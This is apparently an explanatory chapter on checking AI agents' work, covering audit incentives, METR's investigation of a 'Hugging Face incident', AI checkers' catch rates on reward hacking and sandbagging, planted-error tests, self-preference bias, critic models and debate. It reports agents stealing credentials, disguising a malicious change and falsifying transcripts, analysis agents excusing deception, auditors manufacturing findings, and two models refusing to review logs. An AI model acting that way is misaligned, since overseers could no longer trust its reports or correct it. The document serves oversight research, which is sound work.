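Suppose five screeners read 200 transcripts. In 20, an agent steals a password, and all five screeners mark these as misconduct. In another 20, an agent edits its own logs. The guidelines describe log editing badly, so four screeners take it for housekeeping and mark it "clean". The fifth, Dana, marks it as misconduct. The remaining 160 contain no misconduct, and all five screeners mark them "clean".

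The majority vote finds 20 cases of misconduct. By that standard, the other four screeners made no errors, while Dana raised 20 false alarms among 180 innocent transcripts (11%). Dawid and Skene's method then gives log editing a zero probability of being misconduct, because four screeners who seem to catch everything did not flag it. The estimates stop changing immediately, even though the four screeners actually missed half of the misconduct and Dana made no mistakes.

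More transcripts of the same kind would not help. Agreement among the four screeners is strong evidence that they are right only if they err independently, in which case they would hardly ever miss the same 20 transcripts by chance. These screeners made *correlated errors*, which tend to occur together because they share a cause. If Dana had misread the guidelines too, there would have been no disagreement to investigate. A known-answer item with an edited log would have exposed the problem whether or not Dana misread them, but only if somebody in the overseer's office had thought of log editing.

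### How often to audit

Known answers and duplicate labels also affect how workers behave, since someone who expects a check has a reason to do the job properly. Suppose that skimming a transcript saves a screener $2 worth of effort. The overseer audits a share *a* of the items, an audit exposes careless work with probability *c*, and a worker who is found out loses *P* dollars. Skimming then costs the worker *a* × *c* × *P* on average, so care is worthwhile if

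*a* × *c* × *P* ≥ effort saved.

With a 50% catch rate and a $50 penalty, the overseer has to audit at least 2 / (0.5 × 50) = 8% of the items.

If audits sometimes blame careful work, the threat of an audit is weaker, because careful workers can still be penalized. Its strength then depends on the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the overseer has to audit 10% of the items.

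The catch rate here is the chance that an audit exposes carelessness, which can be far lower than the auditor's skill suggests. If 1% of transcripts contain misconduct, a screener who writes "clean" without reading mislabels only 1% of them. An auditor who notices half of the wrong labels will expose this screener in only 0.5% of audits. The required audit rate under the formula is then 800% of the items, so no amount of random rereading can deter this kind of skimming. But if the overseer mixes in transcripts with known misconduct, a screener who always writes "clean" fails every one of them. The catch rate on those transcripts is 100%, so they have to make up only 4% of the items.

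### Inspection games and random audits

The formula treats the audit rate as fixed, but an overseer who pays for audits can change it. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. If workers are always careful, audits waste money, so the overseer stops auditing. Workers then start to skim. Because neither side can settle on one choice, both choose at random in equilibrium.

Suppose an audit costs $10 and exposing a careless label is worth $400 to the overseer. If audits catch half of the careless labels they check, an audit pays for itself when more than 5% of labels are careless. In equilibrium, workers are careless 5% of the time and the overseer audits 8% of items. Doubling the penalty from $50 to $100 lets the overseer halve the audit rate to 4%, but workers are still careless 5% of the time.

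An overseer can do better by publicly committing to an audit rate slightly above 8%. Workers who believe the commitment will always be careful. The audits will then find almost nothing, and a manager looking for savings will be tempted to cancel them, so they need a budget that the manager can't easily cut.

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker made the related point that an authority can save on detection by raising penalties. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken tested the effect of audits on more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut the share of spending that went missing by eight percentage points. Some money still went missing even when an audit was certain, which fits the formula if auditors overlook some theft or if the consequences of being caught are mild.

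### Low pay and small penalties

A penalty of $50 is hard to impose on someone who earns very little. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported on outsourced workers who labelled toxic text to make ChatGPT safer, for whom $50 was more than 25 hours' pay. In practice, an overseer can rarely take more than a worker's outstanding pay and the prospect of future work.

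Suppose a screener earns $3 per transcript and the overseer can withhold payment only for the transcript it audits. The required audit rate is 2 / (0.5 × 3), or 133%, so even auditing every transcript would not make careful screening worthwhile. If one failure forfeits the pay for a whole batch of 50, or $150, the rate needed to deter skimming of a single transcript falls to 2.7%. But a screener who skims the whole batch saves $100 of effort and can still lose only $150, so deterring that takes an audit rate of about 4.4%.

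Forfeiting a whole batch is also harsh on careful workers. If auditors wrongly fault 5% of the careful work they check, about one careful screener in ten would lose the whole $150. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unclear evaluation metrics, loss of access to work and low wages among the problems of US data workers. Higher pay gives workers the same incentive less unfairly, because those with well-paid jobs have more to lose from dismissal. Economists call a wage set above the going rate for this reason an efficiency wage.

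The overseer can offer a bonus for passing instead of a penalty for failing, but workers will adapt to it. Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse a worker who gets a fixed bonus for scoring well enough on *n* known-answer items. As *n* grows, the score becomes more reliable, so the worker can reduce their effort until they expect to score just above the pass mark. The overseer can raise the mark in response, but its loss from being unable to see the worker's effort still shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*). Going from 25 items to 100 cuts that factor by a little more than half. If workers did not adjust their effort, the chance of misjudging them would fall exponentially with *n*.

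### Paying workers to agree

One alternative to expensive trusted checks is to pay workers for agreeing with one another. Economists and computer scientists have designed many such schemes, which they call *peer prediction*. If everyone else reads carefully and reports honestly, a worker's best way to match them is to do the same.

But workers can also agree without reading. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) give the example of students who could all mark each other's essays by length. Screeners could likewise mark every short transcript "clean" and collect the reward for agreeing without making the effort. Gao and colleagues prove that a scheme cannot guarantee that honest effort is the most rewarding outcome for everyone if it relies only on workers' reports and must work without advance knowledge of how those reports relate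 to one another. In some settings, every worker does better if nobody makes the effort.

The overseer can add spot checks to break up this kind of coordination. Gao and colleagues compared two methods that check some answers against a trusted person's. One pays workers for agreeing with each other on the remaining answers, and the other pays a flat amount for them. They proved that, for every suitable agreement scheme they knew of, the first method needs at least as many trusted checks as the second, even though it uses more information.

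An agreement scheme has to give each worker a reason to break from a group that is already coordinating. If unchecked work earns flat pay and checked work is compared with a trusted answer, a worker's pay doesn't depend on what the others do, so a worker who finds care worthwhile will take care even if nobody else does. As with audits, the chance of a check multiplied by the extra reward a careful worker can expect when checked must cover the effort. For example, if the effort is worth $2, matching the trusted answer earns $20, and careful workers match 90% of the time while lazy ones match 50%, the overseer must check at least 25% of the items, since 0.25 × $20 × 0.4 = $2.

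The proof ignores the cost of the rewards, which is more reasonable for course marks than for wages. It also assumes that the trusted answers are unbiased. Gao and colleagues suggest a reward that averages zero for someone who always writes "clean". It pays one unit if the worker's label matches the trusted label on the checked item, and subtracts one if their label for another item matches the trusted label of an unrelated third item. But when only 1% of transcripts contain misconduct, a perfect screener earns an average of only 0.02 units per check. If 8% of items are checked, a unit would have to be worth more than $1,200 to justify $2 of effort per item. As with audits, the overseer would have to check a set of items in which misconduct is far more common than usual.

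### Contractors who check contractors

AI companies often hire their data workers through other firms, so the overseer may not run any of these checks itself. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes OpenAI projects that can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for the data firm Mercor. Other contractors review the work, and part of their job is to catch colleagues who use AI.

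One internal document told these reviewers not to use AI-detection software, which it called unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of someone's work. It also told them not to explain their suspicions, since workers who knew the signs could hide them. Two of the contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. Another, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. These few anonymous accounts cannot show how common either practice is.

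Each extra layer between the overseer and the workers gives the overseer a less direct view of the work. A staffing firm may look like a bad supplier if it reports many bad workers, which gives it a reason to underreport them, and the reviewers may be as underpaid and rushed as the workers. The overseer can test workers and reviewers together, without relying on the firm's account of either, by writing its own known-answer items and sending them through the ordinary queue.

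### How often workers use AI

Workers can save effort by pasting the task into a chatbot. Their answers may be good, but the overseer has paid for human judgement. If many workers consult the same model, they are also likely to make the same errors, so duplicate labels will look more reliable than they are.

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts and estimated, from keystrokes and the text itself, that 33% to 46% had used a language model. Summarising is an easy task to hand to a chatbot, and they warned that the figure might not apply elsewhere. Later work by Veselovsky and others found that up to 24% of workers used AI even after being asked not to (cited in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, 2025).

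Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, went further and built an AI agent that completes whole surveys in the character of an invented person. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. This result doesn't measure how many real respondents are agents. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a survey's checks is much easier than maintaining a credible account on a platform that tracks its members over time. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it.

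A Prolific-funded study found few such agents. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers, but around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The flagged responses were so poor that they probably came from old-fashioned scripts. Westwood points to Prolific's financial interest and notes that outsiders cannot test its detection tool.

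The best evidence on people who get help from a chatbot comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly shared their chat histories and their records of completed studies. The researchers matched the times and contents of the two to see when someone had asked ChatGPT for help with a task. An AI model classified the chats, and its labels for 100 submissions agreed with people's at a kappa of 0.76.

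Of the 408 workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but they used it for only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. Use did not detectably increase between December 2022 and February 2026. The most frequent 5% of users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, so an overseer would learn more by tracking each worker over time than by examining answers one at a time.

The 1% figure could be too low, because 77% of these workers also used other AI services more than once a month, and the study did not include those chats. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT regularly. The rate may well be higher for long jobs such as screening transcripts, because Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use on tasks that took longer and paid more.

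Workers were paid for 99.6% of the submissions they made with ChatGPT's help, about the same as for the rest. They were paid for all 60 that had a payment decision and instructions visibly forbidding AI. By the audit formula, the expected penalty was close to zero, so a purely selfish worker would have used ChatGPT whenever it saved effort. Most did not, so many people will do careful work with less auditing than the formula requires for someone who cares only about money. But a low average rate of ChatGPT use offers little protection if the few heavy users happen to handle the transcripts that matter.

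### Deterring AI workers

An AI agent earns no wages, and the copy that skimmed a transcript usually stops running when its task ends. A penalty can still affect AI workers if the developer trains the model on audit results or the overseer replaces it with another model.

The audit condition also applies when training rewards a model for finished work and subtracts points for faults that auditors find. The model will tend to learn carelessness if it gains more from finishing quickly than it loses, on average, from audits. The developer can subtract as many points as it likes, so the penalty isn't limited by low pay as it is for workers. But the catch rate matters more for models than for paid workers, because training also favours errors that reviewers miss.

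An overseer that only rents a model cannot train it. It can replace the model, which gives the developer a commercial reason to improve the next version but has no obvious effect on a copy in the middle of a task. It is also unclear whether an agent will work more carefully if it expects to be checked. The agents in the Hugging Face incident expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, and they falsified the record.

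The overseer still learns a lot from auditing AI workers, even if the audits deter nothing. Spread over 50 human screeners, 300 readings amount to six per person, too few to judge anyone, but if copies of one model did all the screening under the same instructions, all 300 are evidence about the same worker. The overseer can also test a model on thousands of known-answer items before giving it any real work, whereas a contractor would expect to be paid for doing them. But Westwood's agent passed nearly every check meant to expose inattentive people, so the overseer needs items based on the mistakes that models make, such as very long transcripts in which the misconduct comes near the end.

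## Using AI models to check the work

METR and Redwood Research's August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face incident is the fullest public account of AI models checking AI agents' work. Three people had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, so one person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to read 1,300 transcripts of even that length.

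The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents. These analysis agents read the whole collection twelve times, each time looking for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. They listed the most relevant entries in each stretch of text and rated each entry's importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote reports.

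The work used about $400,000 of computing credit and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis on three of the twelve topics.

### How METR checked its agents

The investigators spot-checked the analysis by reading parts of the transcripts themselves. The analysis agents had picked most of these passages, and the investigators chose only a few at random, so the checks revealed little about what the agents had overlooked. Many passages also made little sense without a lot of surrounding context.

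METR had a better test of whether the transcripts were complete. The agents under investigation had left more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, which gave METR a separate record to compare with the transcripts. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. It linked another six to an agent in the transcripts without finding the action, and could not link the last one to any agent.

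One miss in 100 gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 4.7% on the miss rate. This is consistent with METR's conclusion that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. METR puts the share recorded in the transcripts a little lower, at just over 90%, because many transcripts have gaps.

In an earlier version of this test, METR's analysis agent missed at least half of the messages it could have traced. It had only about 285 transcripts and traced just three of 15 messages about the attack, while OpenAI found six by searching the same transcripts more thoroughly. Even six out of 15 meant that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts, and OpenAI later supplied a much larger set.

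The investigators also had to work out when each action happened, since the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They started from moments when an agent happened to see the real time and estimated the times in between. To test this method, they hid known times one by one and compared each with its estimate. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds. However, known times tend to cluster, so the tests mostly covered cases where the method was likely to work well.

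METR therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The method had read ten of these times directly from a transcript, and they were right to within seconds. The other ten were estimates, which were right to within a few minutes. This is reassuring, but ten good estimates out of ten only rule out a failure rate above 26%. METR warns that some estimates near the start or end of a transcript may be wrong by hours.

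### Errors found late

One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified passages in the transcripts. METR came across them in follow-up work, added a search specifically for tampering, and eventually counted at least 96 cases.

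GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR then had a second analysis agent, running the same model, review the case. It made the mistake worse by suggesting that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

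METR's investigators did not notice their analysis agents lying, but they are not confident that they would have. They worried that reading the transcripts might make GPT-5.6 Sol more inclined to collude, since it was one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. They also could not rule out that their searches had missed a few more serious cases of deception, or that the logs had been successfully edited after the fact.

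METR's researchers believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. But that much time wasn't available, so the realistic alternative to using agents was to leave most of the transcripts unread. Some of the findings deserve more trust than others. METR checked the completeness of its data against a separate record, but its explanations of why agents acted as they did often rely on summaries that nobody checked in full.

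### Catch rates on labelled transcripts

Researchers need transcripts whose correct labels they already know to measure how often an AI checker is right. METR's *MALT* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found that 1,014 were harmless and 1,676 showed some kind of labelled behaviour. The two main kinds are reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

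An AI checker usually gives each transcript a score, and the overseer sets the threshold above which a transcript is flagged. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR ran its checker on transcripts of agents that had done only their assigned task, then set the threshold so that the checker flagged 5% of these runs. A lower threshold would catch more misconduct but raise more false alarms.

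The best checkers of 2025 caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaviour in MALT at a fixed false alarm rate of 5%. A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reran the tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. The best of these caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging at the same false alarm rate.

Two other recent models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have changed this, but they stayed close to METR's wording to keep the results comparable. An overseer needs to find out whether a model refuses such reviews before relying on it, and to count any transcript it refuses to review as unchecked.

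Sandbagging is probably harder to catch than reward hacking because less of it shows in what the agent does. An agent that cheats on a coding task usually leaves the cheat in its code, but deliberate failure may look like honest failure, with the only evidence in the agent's written reasoning. METR found that access to the reasoning was essential for detecting sandbagging but made little difference for detecting reward hacking.

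These catch rates may be too optimistic for real misconduct. METR found its natural examples of reward hacking through odd scores, keyword searches and some AI classification, so nobody knows how well a checker would do on cases that all these methods missed. METR staged most of the sandbagging by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, then having another model edit the reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction. Many of the resulting examples are obvious. METR says that doing well on MALT is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

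### More flags than the staff can read

Suppose the developer runs a checker like this on the 10,000 transcripts, of which 1% contain misconduct. It correctly flags 80% of the 100 bad transcripts, or 80, and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 innocent ones, or 495. Only about one in seven of the 575 flagged transcripts contains misconduct, and the staff have time to read only 300.

The proportion of correct flags depends heavily on how common misconduct is:

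| Share of transcripts with misconduct | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

The flags are still very useful. If the staff read a random 300 of the 575 flagged transcripts, they will see about 42 of the 100 bad ones, compared with about three if they read a random 300 from the whole archive. They can do better still by starting with the highest scores. But 20 of the bad transcripts have no flag, so the staff will miss them whatever order they read the flagged ones in.

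A second AI checker could reduce the number of flags. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would keep 64 of the 80 true flags and about 25 of the 495 false ones. The staff could easily read all 89. But the two checkers together would miss 36 of the 100 bad transcripts. Their errors would also be independent only if the checkers were very different. A copy of the first model would probably repeat many of its false alarms.

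Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but can't feasibly catch nearly every case. The first claim is right, although the obvious way to make the estimate works badly when misconduct is rare.

### Estimating the overall rate

Let *p* be the share of transcripts with misconduct, *c* the catch rate and *a* the false alarm rate. The share of transcripts that the checker flags, *f*, is then *cp* + *a*(1 − *p*). Rearranging this gives

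*p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*).

In the example, the checker flags 5.75% of the transcripts, so *p* is (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 1%. Nobody has to read a transcript to get this figure, and it doesn't matter that most of the flags are wrong.

The overseer never knows the false alarm rate exactly. Someone who measured a rate of 5% on about 1,000 innocent transcripts, roughly the number METR reviewed, would know only that the true rate was probably between 3.7% and 6.5%. With 5.75% of the archive flagged, the estimated share of transcripts with misconduct could be anything from zero to about 2.7%. If 10% of the transcripts contained misconduct, the same uncertainty would matter much less, and the estimate would fall between about 8% and 11.5%.

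When misconduct is rare, the overseer can have the staff read a random sample of the flags. If they read 300 of the 575 and confirm 42, there are probably about 80 real cases among all the flags, with a 95% range of roughly 64 to 96. Dividing by the 80% catch rate gives an estimate of 100 cases in the archive, with a range of 80 to 120. This calculation doesn't need the false alarm rate because the staff identify false alarms as they read. If they had instead read 300 random transcripts from the whole archive and found three cases, the range would have been about 20 to 290.

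This estimate is only as accurate as the catch rate used to calculate it. If the checker really catches 60% of misconduct, 80 true flags imply 133 cases. The staff can't easily measure the catch rate by reading unflagged transcripts, because only 20 of those 9,425 contain misconduct. Even if they read 300, they would more likely than not find none of the 20.

Trends are easier to estimate than levels. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used AI judges on 8,600 real transcripts to measure how often coding agents overstated their success or weakened the systems that monitor them, partly to find out whether such behaviour was increasing. If the checker's error rates stay the same, the change in misconduct is the change in the share flagged divided by *c* − *a*. A rise in the share flagged from 5.75% to 6.5% would mean misconduct had gone from 1% to 2%, and a slightly wrong false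 alarm rate would hardly affect the estimated size of the rise. But a new version of the agents may write differently and set off more false alarms, which would look like a rise in misconduct.

### Measuring a checker with planted errors

Too few missed cases turn up by chance, so the overseer has to create test cases. The staff can take transcripts they have read and found clean, insert misconduct into copies, and mix the copies with the originals. They then run the checker on the mix with the same prompt and settings it will have in real use. Unlike a human reader, an AI checker can read hundreds of planted cases at little cost. If it catches 160 of 200, its estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 85%.

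That average can hide large differences between kinds of misconduct. Suppose half of the 200 planted cases are blatant and half are subtle, and the checker catches 98 of the blatant ones and 62 of the subtle ones. If most real misconduct is subtle, the figure to use is closer to 62% than 80%. The overseer should therefore report a separate catch rate for each kind.

The planting must not leave detectable signs. If only the doctored transcripts go through an editing program, a checker may learn to recognise the editing. METR avoided this by running every reasoning trace in MALT through the same procedure, including those with nothing to remove. Its staff then looked at a hundred of the results and found no incorrect edits.

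A second problem is deciding what counts as misconduct. *Misalignment classifiers* points out that a transcript alone doesn't show intent. An agent that fails a test by mistake and one that fails on purpose could produce identical transcripts. No checker could tell these apart, so a low catch rate may be due more to the labels than to the checker. Defining misconduct by what the agent did, such as using a password without permission, avoids much of this problem but excludes deliberate failure.

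Researchers have also planted faults in whole models. For a test called AuditBench, Anthropic trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it when asked. An auditor has to question the model and work out what is wrong with it.

Tests like this can give much worse results than labelled transcripts. In an exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, one team prepared models that sandbagged and another tried to identify them. Prompts, including ones meant to get a model to confess, did not reliably separate the sandbagging models from harmless ones. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity did somewhat better at first. Then the first team added distracting behaviours that set off false alarms, and the second team lost confidence in the classifiers. So the false alarm rate an overseer measures on ordinary transcripts may not hold once someone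 is trying to raise it. In *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, AI auditors also struggled to tell sabotaged research code from honest code.

### What two checkers both missed

Planted errors measure how well a checker finds the kinds of misconduct that somebody thought to plant. The overseer can also have two checkers look for real cases, and use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many cases both missed. Ecologists use this method to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and see what proportion of the next catch has marks.

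Suppose two AI checkers screen the 10,000 transcripts and the staff go through all the flags. They confirm 40 cases that the first checker flagged and 30 that the second flagged, including 20 that both flagged. The second checker found 20 of the first one's 40, which suggests that it catches half of all cases. Its 30 should then be half of the total, so there are about 60 cases:

total ≈ 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

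Together the checkers found 50 different cases (40 + 30 − 20) out of an estimated total of about 60, so about ten are still missing. Sampling error alone gives the total a 95% range of roughly 50 to 70.

The calculation assumes that the cases the first checker found are no easier for the second checker to find than the others. Suppose there are really 100 cases, and the checkers find none of the 40 that come near the end of very long transcripts, where neither model reads carefully. Among the other 60, they find 40 and 30, with 20 in common, as before. The estimate is still 60, but the checkers have missed 50 cases instead of ten.

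The estimate is also too low when some cases are simply harder for both checkers to catch. Suppose 50 of 100 cases are easy and 50 are hard, and each checker independently catches 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each catches 50 cases, including 34 that both catch, so together they catch 66. The formula estimates a total of about 74, which implies that they missed only about eight, but they missed 34.

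The formula will instead give too high a total if one checker specialises in code and the other in misleading reports, because they will find few of the same cases. Two general-purpose models with similar training are much more likely to miss the same cases, so the overseer should treat the total they produce as a minimum.

Planted errors can show how often two checkers miss the same things. If each checker misses 20 of 100 planted errors and their misses are independent, they should have about four misses in common. If they have 15 in common, their blind spots overlap heavily. A human reader would make a better partner for an AI checker than a second model, because people probably miss different things. But 300 random readings would find only about three cases, far too few to compare what the person and the AI miss.

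### Models that favour their own work

Shared blind spots are especially likely when the checker and the worker are the same model. A commenter on *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* explains that judging an answer partly requires answering the question, and copies of one model tend to give the same answer. A copy will therefore often approve a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake.

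Models may also prefer their own style. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes a study in which models screening résumés consistently preferred those they had written themselves to those by people or other models, even when the content was equally good. The bias against human-written résumés ranged from 68% to 88% across the main models.

Stronger models still have this problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better work by people. They also struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks. METR had the same complaint about its analysis agents, whose long reports often failed to highlight what mattered most.

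The simplest precaution is to use a checker from a different developer. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because developers train their models on much of the same text. Giving the checker the work in a fresh conversation also helps, because a model often rates a risky action as less risky when it has just taken that action itself than when the action is presented as someone else's. Hall and Thompson are still studying whether a model can fairly audit another from the same company, so the size of this bias in transcript screening is unknown.

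### People who defer to AI

In the plans above, people read the flagged transcripts and decide which flags are right. This assumes they make up their own minds, but people often go along with automated advice.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that usually warned them of events but missed a few. Students with the aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for students without it, apparently because they watched the instruments less closely.

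Expertise gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggested rating was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

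An overseer's staff face the same temptation to defer when an AI checker confidently explains why a transcript is harmless. METR's investigators knew their agents had faults but still had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent because there was too much to read. Conversely, when six flags in seven are false, readers may get used to dismissing them and dismiss the true one too.

One remedy is for readers to record their own verdict before they see the checker's. The overseer can also mix in some unflagged transcripts without identifying them, so that readers can't assume every transcript they see was flagged. To measure how much readers defer to the checker, the overseer can attach a wrong AI verdict to some transcripts with known answers and compare readers' error rate on these with their rate on similar transcripts without a verdict. These steps take reading time, and the unflagged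 transcripts use up some of the 300 readings. The steps are probably still worthwhile, because without them a human confirmation may add very little to the flag.

### From written critiques to trained auditors

When a checker points to a specific fault instead of giving only a verdict, the reader can look at the lines in question and more easily avoid deferring to it. Researchers have been working since at least 2022 on models that write such critiques.

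In 2022, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries of short texts (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). People who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone, and the critiques also helped with deliberately misleading summaries. But the models sometimes seemed able to recognise a bad summary without being able to describe what was wrong with it, so an overseer who relied only on written critiques would miss that information.

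In 2024, OpenAI moved on to computer code with *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs into model-written code and describe each one as a reviewer would, then trained a critic model on these examples. The critic caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors.

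The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead the person reading. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. This is the study's most useful result for overseers because it suggests that people can filter out a critic's false alarms without losing many of the real bugs it finds. Overseers can also expose invented faults by having a second model debate the first.

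Later auditing tools, such as Petri (2025), use a model to try to provoke misbehaviour instead of just reading finished work. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an auditor to do this better. They had it question models whose instructions contained a hidden behaviour, and rewarded it for its investigations.

Rosu and Wang's first two attempts to train an auditor went wrong. One rewarded the auditor for findings that looked concerning, and the other for getting the hidden behaviour right. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings, or to announce conclusions they had not established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and reward the better one. This reward was harder to exploit. The auditor kept its false alarm rate low only if some of the models it trained on had no hidden behaviour.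 In the best version, half of the training used such models.

Paid screeners can save effort by writing "clean" every time, so an overseer needs to test them with plenty of items that contain misconduct. If the overseer doesn't know whether a checker is more likely to miss misconduct or to report it falsely, the test also needs plenty of items without misconduct.

After training, an auditor based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6. It scored above 99% on the test for false alarms. It also did well on AuditBench, where the models had learned their hidden behaviours in training. But Rosu and Wang note that earlier auditing systems had largely failed against AuditBench models hardened to resist them. Matching Opus 4.6 is also a modest standard by late 2026. An auditor's score on planted behaviours doesn't show how it would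 do against a model hiding something its developers had never thought of planting.

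## Letting workers challenge each other's results

An AI checker working alone can miss misconduct without anyone noticing. An overseer can instead give two workers the same job and let each challenge the other's result. The overseer can then look where they disagree, and a judge who couldn't have done the work can sometimes tell which worker is right.

### One wrong step in a million

Suppose two workers add up the same list of a million numbers and report different totals. A judge who has no time to redo the sum can ask both workers for their running total after the first 500,000 numbers. If those totals match, at least one worker made a mistake in the second half, and if they differ, at least one made a mistake in the first. The judge then asks for the running total in the middle of that half, and so on. After ten questions the disputed stretch is under 1,000 numbers, and after 20 it is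 a single number. The workers agree on the total before that number and disagree on the total after it, so the judge does one addition and sees who is wrong.

A dishonest worker cannot avoid this outcome. Whatever they answer at each midpoint, there is still a stretch that starts where the two workers agree and ends where they disagree. The honest worker only has to keep reporting the true totals. The method works even if only one addition in a million is wrong, whereas rechecking 300 additions at random would give the judge a 0.03% chance of finding the error.

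*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) shows how to settle disputes about any efficient computation, using an approach called *refereed delegation*. Instead of a running total, the workers send the judge hashes of the computer's full memory after a given step. To check the last disputed step, the judge needs only the few pieces of memory that the step uses, and a Merkle tree proves that these belong to the state both workers agreed on. According to *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), the judge's effort grows only with the logarithms of the number of steps and the size of the memory. A computation of a billion steps takes about 30 questions, compared with about 20 for a million steps.

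The method assumes that at least one worker is honest. This is a much weaker condition than a majority vote requires, because one honest worker can defeat any number of dishonest ones by disputing their results in turn. But if all the workers are dishonest and give different answers, the judge will expose all but one and accept a wrong result. If they all give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute to settle. Two copies of one AI model could easily do this, since they tend to share mistakes.

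*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to the training of AI models, where one state can take up many gigabytes. The workers save a limited number of checkpoints and compare their hashes. They then rerun only the stretch where the hashes first differ, saving checkpoints more often, and repeat this until they reach a single training step. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the reruns amount to less than 6% of the training. The workers then narrow the dispute to one operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication, and the judge computes only that operation.

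This works only if honest workers get identical results, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that performs additions in the same order on every chip. The software slowed a Llama model with a billion parameters by about 60%. Two workers each do the whole job, so the total computation is at least twice that of the job alone, though under ten times. A cryptographic proof that the work was correct would take at least 10,000 times as much.

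### The rules of AI debate

Most safety work is not a computation with a fixed list of steps. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar contest for questions in ordinary language. Two AI models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, and developers train both to win.

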